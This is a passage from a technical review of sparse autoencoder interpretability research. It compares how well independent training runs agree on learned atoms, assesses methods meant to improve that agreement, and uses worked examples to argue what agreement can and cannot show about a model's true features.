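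Li also compares what the two atoms add at the layer itself. Let c be the cosine between the atoms, ρ the cosine between their weights across all inputs, and r the ratio of the sizes of those weights. The relative squared difference is then

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

which is never less than 1 − c²ρ². Keeping this below a quarter requires c to be at least 0.87, even if both atoms are active on exactly the same inputs. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the difference is at least 0.51. Li found that this calculation predicted the outcome at the model's output correctly for nearly all pairs. If language models behave in the same way, the published shares of matched atoms overstate how many atoms one could swap between runs.

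### How much disagreement has no known cause?

The mean cosine for Pythia-160M in Song and colleagues' table is 0.17 below 1, and differences in frequency account for at most about 0.06 of this. If Pythia's dominant direction affects 1 percent of the atoms, and those atoms match no better than chance, the direction accounts for at most another 0.01. About 60 percent of the shortfall then has no measured cause. This estimate is rough and could be well off, because it combines SAEs with different widths and training data.

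Features that share a few dimensions are the most promising explanation for the remainder. They produce disagreement in synthetic data, the unstable atoms of different runs lie in a common region, and the experiment with the dominant direction shows that this kind of ambiguity occurs in real models. But none of these results shows what fraction of unstable atoms belong to such groups. Some of the remainder could also come from the wrong width or from local optima, where a run has learned a worse set of atoms instead of an equally good one.

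One could distinguish these possibilities by swapping corresponding groups of unstable atoms between two runs and refitting the codes. If the runs had only learned different bases for the same subspace, the reconstruction error would stay about the same. If the error rose for one run and fell for the other, at least one run had stopped at a poor optimum.

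## Can training be changed so that runs agree, and what would agreement show?

Most attempts to make runs agree remove one of the obstacles described so far: nonnegative weights, overlapping atoms, a weak encoder, or a choice between dictionaries that fit about equally well. Several of these methods raise agreement on real activations, but they usually increase reconstruction error too. The value of the extra agreement depends on whether it comes from the data or the method.

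### Signed weights, less overlap and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues applied the changes they had tested on synthetic data to activations from Pythia-160M and DINOv2. AbsTopK allows negative weights, iSAE adds a penalty on overlapping atoms, and iSAE-ME also has a five-step encoder. All runs used m = 4,096 and k = 40.

| Model | SAE | Squared error | Mean matched cosine | Overlap, SAE encoder | Overlap, OMP |
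|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
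| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

Allowing negative weights gave the highest matched cosine on both models and increased the error by 7 to 8 percent. On Pythia, two runs shared about 31 of 40 active atoms, up from 23. Part of that gain may come from how overlap is measured, because pairing an atom with the opposite of its counterpart lowers the overlap for TopK but not for AbsTopK. On DINOv2, the overlap hardly changed.

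The penalty on overlap made the dictionaries better suited to a solver. On Pythia, it increased the number of atoms shared between the codes that OMP found in different runs, but reduced the number shared between the SAEs' own codes. The atoms themselves also matched slightly less well across runs. On DINOv2, the penalty made both kinds of code agree more.

The five-step encoder had the lowest error on both models, but its atoms and supports agreed less than those of the standard TopK SAE. Its dictionaries contribute to the disagreement too, because OMP codes from them also agreed less than those from the iSAE dictionaries. On Pythia, however, the difference between two runs' codes, relative to the length of a code, was smaller for iSAE-ME (0.297) than for TopK (0.492). This could happen if the iSAE-ME runs agree on the large weights and differ mainly on the small ones.

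According to the abstract, iSAE has lower error and better stability than TopK. But on real activations, no single version has both lower error and better-matched atoms.

Nelson and colleagues blame optimisation for the poor agreement of iSAE-ME. Another possibility is that a one-step encoder works well only with dictionaries whose atoms are easy to detect with a single matrix product, and a better encoder removes that restriction. Removing it did not reduce agreement on synthetic data, because an exact solution existed and every run could find it. On Pythia there may be no exact solution, and the better encoder may allow more dictionaries to reach about the same error. Nobody has tested this. If the iSAE-ME runs ended with clearly different errors, that would favour optimisation as the explanation.

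The five-step encoder increased training time on Pythia from about four hours to five. Nelson and colleagues write that their changes scale very well. But for a dictionary of 65,536 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, the extra matrix would have 4.3 billion entries, about 14 times as many as the encoder and decoder together.

More stable atoms weren't more useful either. AbsTopK had the most stable atoms on Pythia but did worst on a test of whether removing an atom affects one concept without affecting others (0.031, against 0.043 for TopK and iSAE). TopK did best on a test that removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. Nelson and colleagues point out that this second test may favour TopK because the test sets atoms to zero, which has a clearer meaning when weights can't be negative, as in TopK.

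### Ordered dictionaries

Wang and colleagues change the loss so that the atoms have a fixed order. Their ordered SAE must reconstruct each activation well from the first atom alone, from the first two, and so on:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p_\ell\,\|x-D\Lambda_\ell z\|^2$$

Here $\Lambda_\ell$ keeps the first ℓ entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, and $p_\ell$ is the importance of that prefix. A Matryoshka SAE does the same for only a few prefixes.

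Matching already accounts for the arbitrary order of atoms when runs are compared. The ordered loss is useful because it can break ties between dictionaries that fit equally well. For example, if the atoms must be perpendicular and there is no sparsity limit, the ordinary loss determines only the subspace they span. The ordered loss also determines the directions within that subspace, starting with the one along which the data vary most. This might help with groups of features that share a few dimensions, unless the data vary equally in every direction.

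But the direction of greatest variation isn't always a feature. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), let the samples be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let k = 2. If each prefix has weight 1/2, the true dictionary has a total loss of 1. A dictionary whose first atom is halfway between the features, at (0.71, 0.71), and whose second is (0.71, −0.71) has a total loss of 0.75, even if coefficients must be nonnegative. The true dictionary therefore isn't the global minimum, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' recovery theorem.

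Their synthetic results are better than this example suggests. On the earlier data with 100 features, ordering raised the mean cosine with the true features from 0.479 to 0.814, and that between runs from 0.572 to 0.664. The SAEs also froze atoms one after another during training, which Wang and colleagues found to help. In a second test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordinary TopK SAEs recovered the features about as well as ordered ones.

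On Gemma-2-2B, with m = 4,096 and k = 80, the early atoms of ordered SAEs agreed well across seeds, but agreement dropped sharply for later atoms. Over the whole dictionary, ordered SAEs agreed less than Matryoshka SAEs. On Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs agreed more than one type of Matryoshka SAE only for about the first 128 atoms, and another type was more stable overall. The ordered SAEs also took more compute to train and reconstructed slightly worse on Gemma. Wang and colleagues compared them only with Matryoshka SAEs on these models, so we don't know whether ordering improves on a standard TopK SAE.

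Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of SAEs on different text collections, the Pile and Dolma. When both SAEs started from the same seed, the matched atoms of the ordered SAEs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 and appeared in almost the same order. They suspect that the atoms late in the order hardly moved from their starting weights. If so, much of this agreement came from the shared seed.

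### Atoms taken from the data or from other runs

Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs for vision models in 2025. As Nelson and colleagues describe the method, each atom must be in the convex hull of the data, so it is a weighted average of data vectors. This constraint excludes many dictionaries that would otherwise fit and keeps atoms from staying at random directions far from the data. Nelson and colleagues report that it raised the matched cosine between runs. Song and colleagues warn that it may make the dictionary less expressive, since an atom can't leave the hull even if that would lower the error.

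A more direct method, Mutual Feature Regularization, trains SAEs together and forces their atoms to align. Agreement between those SAEs is poor evidence about the data, because the training is designed to produce it.

Gerasimov and colleagues leave training unchanged and select atoms afterwards. They pool the atoms from several independent runs and discard any atom whose cosine similarity to one already kept is at least 0.7. Then they estimate how often each remaining atom reappears across runs, build a new dictionary from the 16,384 most reproducible atoms, and train it briefly.

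The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on a standard set of benchmarks. A dictionary made from the least reproducible atoms did much worse, and one made from randomly selected atoms was in between. By contrast, when different SAE types are compared, the more stable ones tend to reconstruct worse. A modest number of source runs was enough to exclude most unstable atoms.

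The method must train several SAEs to produce one, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that a single training run might not achieve the same result. The number of stable atoms may also be limited. About half of the atoms in one of their GPT-2 runs are stable, and since nearly every run contains these atoms, pooling more runs should add few new stable atoms. The rest of the dictionary probably consists of atoms that reappear in only some runs.

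The short training at the end also made some atoms less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction. The result also suggests that the ordinary loss doesn't favour the stable dictionary, and that longer training might undo more of the selection. A direct test of agreement would build two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them after training. High reappearance rates in ordinary runs only suggest that the two would agree.

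### Changing the language model

All the methods so far take the activations as given. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, instead adapt the language model to the SAE. They first continue training an existing TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with the loss

$$\frac{\|x-\hat x\|}{\|x\|}+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2$$

where the second term pushes the atoms towards being perpendicular. Then they freeze the dictionary, insert the SAE after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, and fine-tune the model around it. From then on, every activation passes through the SAE, so the later layers receive exact combinations of 20 atoms.

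This removes the reconstruction error that violated the theorems' conditions on Pythia. The penalty addresses coherence, but with 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, it can't push the mean squared cosine between atoms more than about 4 percent below its value for random directions. The coherence test for k = 20 requires every cosine to be below 1/39, or 0.026. This isn't impossible for a dictionary of that size, but the closest pair of random atoms would have a cosine of about 0.13. The penalty reduces the sum over all pairs, which can be small even if a few pairs are very close.

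The strongest penalty made it easier to change one concept at a time. Miller and colleagues replaced the atom for one first name with the atom for another while the model solved arithmetic word problems. The new name appeared in 74.9 percent of the answers, compared with 62.2 percent without the penalty, and accuracy didn't differ significantly. The strongest penalty also led to slightly fewer other changes in the text and in the active atoms than no penalty did, but two weaker penalties led to more. Changing a name doesn't affect the arithmetic, so this is a fairly easy test.

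Barez and colleagues write that this approach gives activations a unique representation and lets researchers recover the features reliably. Miller and colleagues make a weaker claim, calling their method "a possible route" to better identifiability. Their main experiments test interventions and don't compare runs from different seeds.

Comparing seeds in the usual way would also be misleading here. If Miller and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with a different initial SAE, they might get different atoms, but each dictionary would be the true one for its own adapted model. A better test would keep one adapted model fixed, train new SAEs on the vectors its later layers receive, and check whether they find the built-in dictionary. Even then, the result might not apply to the original Gemma.

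### What can we infer from a high score?

If two runs learn different atoms for the same feature, at least one of the atoms must be wrong, but the error can be small. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart, so at least one is 18 degrees or more from the feature. Both could still have a cosine of 0.95 with it.

To estimate recovery from agreement, we need to know whether the runs make the same errors. If their errors are unrelated, the cosine between two atoms is about the square of each atom's cosine with the true feature, so a cosine of 0.8 between runs would mean a cosine of about 0.89 with the feature.

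The synthetic results of Wang and colleagues show that this estimate is unreliable. For the ordered SAE, the agreement of 0.664 implies a cosine of 0.815 with the true features, and the measured cosine was 0.814. For the ordinary SAE on the same data, the agreement of 0.572 implies a cosine of 0.76, but the measured cosine was only 0.479. The ordinary SAEs apparently made some of the same mistakes, because runs with unrelated errors should hardly agree more with each other than with the true features.

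Even a ranking of SAEs by agreement across seeds can be wrong about which one recovers the true features better. In Wang and colleagues' test, the ordinary SAE agreed more across seeds than a Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups (0.572 against 0.538) but recovered the features less well (0.479 against 0.502). These differences are small, and the ordered SAE came first on both scores. Song and colleagues found that agreement and recovery rose and fell together during training, and they recommend agreement as a substitute when the true features are unknown.

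A constraint can produce perfect agreement on the wrong dictionary. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the samples be (4, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 4), so that both features are present every time. With nonnegative weights and k = 2, any two atoms reproduce the samples exactly as long as all the samples lie between them. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore fit, including the true one. Now require each atom to be a weighted average of samples, up to its length, as in a strict archetypal SAE. Both atoms must then lie between (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the only exact fit is

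$$(0.8,\,0.6)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.6,\,0.8)$$

All runs that reach zero error agree perfectly, yet each atom is 37 degrees from its feature. If each feature sometimes occurred alone, the same constraint would select the true features. Whether the constraint helps therefore depends on whether each feature sometimes occurs alone, which can't be determined from agreement between runs.

Runs can also disagree when the data determine a single dictionary. For example, four features might form two pairs, with a cosine of 0.6 within each pair and 0 between pairs. With k = 1, the data lie on four lines, which fix the dictionary. Run A might learn the first pair exactly but cover the second with one atom halfway between its features, leaving its fourth atom always inactive. Run B might do the same with the pairs swapped. The halfway atom has a cosine of 0.89 with both of its features, and turning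 it toward either one raises the error. The inactive atom gets no training signal, so neither run improves.

Each run's atoms have a mean cosine of about 0.72 with the true features, but the mean between the runs is only about 0.45, if the inactive atoms match nothing. Both runs have a mean squared error of 0.1, so comparing their errors wouldn't reveal the problem. A third run that found all four features would have zero error, which would show that A and B had stopped too early. Error can't show this as clearly on real activations, because nobody knows the lowest possible error.

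Agreement between different methods would be better evidence than agreement between seeds, because different constraints are less likely to cause the same mistake. Barez and colleagues recommend trying several types of SAE for this reason. They also recommend testing whether removing an atom removes the concept, whether adding it produces the concept, and whether either intervention changes anything else. These tests can support a claim about one atom even when the rest of the dictionary varies between runs.

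### Four views of what an SAE finds

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't list the features the model really uses. Part of their evidence is that atoms found in only one run can still be easy to interpret. One such atom responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A description of this atom scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it is active, although the atom paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

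This is good evidence that a single run misses things that another run finds, but weaker evidence that no correct list exists. Local optima, the proposed cause of the disagreement, can occur even when only one dictionary is correct, as the four-feature example shows.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that runs can agree closely if researchers choose the SAE and its training carefully, citing their mean cosine of about 0.80. They want papers that compare or release SAEs to report agreement alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. For a single applied study, they accept that longer training may be a better use of computing power than comparing runs, but they would count the missing comparison as a limitation.

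The two groups disagree about how consistent better training can make separate runs. Their headline figures conflict less than they appear to, because one is a mean cosine and the other is a share of atoms. Song and colleagues don't claim that agreement proves an atom is real. They warn that consistent dictionaries can still lead to plausible but wrong explanations, and recommend separate tests for that. Paulo and Belrose could accept all of this and still deny that any one dictionary is complete.

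Song and colleagues define canonical units of analysis as unique, complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that SAE atoms aren't canonical units, mainly because atoms split as the dictionary gets wider. They also trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, and it split many of them into smaller parts.

Agreement between seeds can't refute this argument. The figure of more than 90 percent that Paulo and Belrose cite for small ReLU SAEs comes partly from the same work. If every run with 4,096 atoms learned the same atom for dogs, and every run with 65,536 atoms replaced it with the same set of atoms for breeds, the runs at each width would agree perfectly. We still wouldn't know which set to call the model's features, or whether there is a right choice. Song and colleagues see agreement as a step towards canonical features, but in this example complete agreement wouldn't bring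 us much closer to them.

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs. Their standard is stricter than Song and colleagues' because it covers the codes as well as the atoms. They argue that if two runs suggest different mechanisms for the same model, both can't be correct. This is convincing when the two accounts contradict each other, but different atoms don't always give contradictory accounts. For example, two sets of atoms can be different bases for the same plane and describe the same computation. Barez and colleagues advise treating the atoms of an SAE as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

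The conflict with Paulo and Belrose therefore depends on how the SAE will be used. An atom that reliably detects a concept or changes a model's behaviour in a controlled way can be useful even if it appears in only one run, and researchers can test directly whether it does either. A claim that an atom is a basic unit of the model's computation requires agreement between runs and much other evidence. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features to check that it will never lie. Even perfect agreement would not be enough for that, because every run could miss the same feature.
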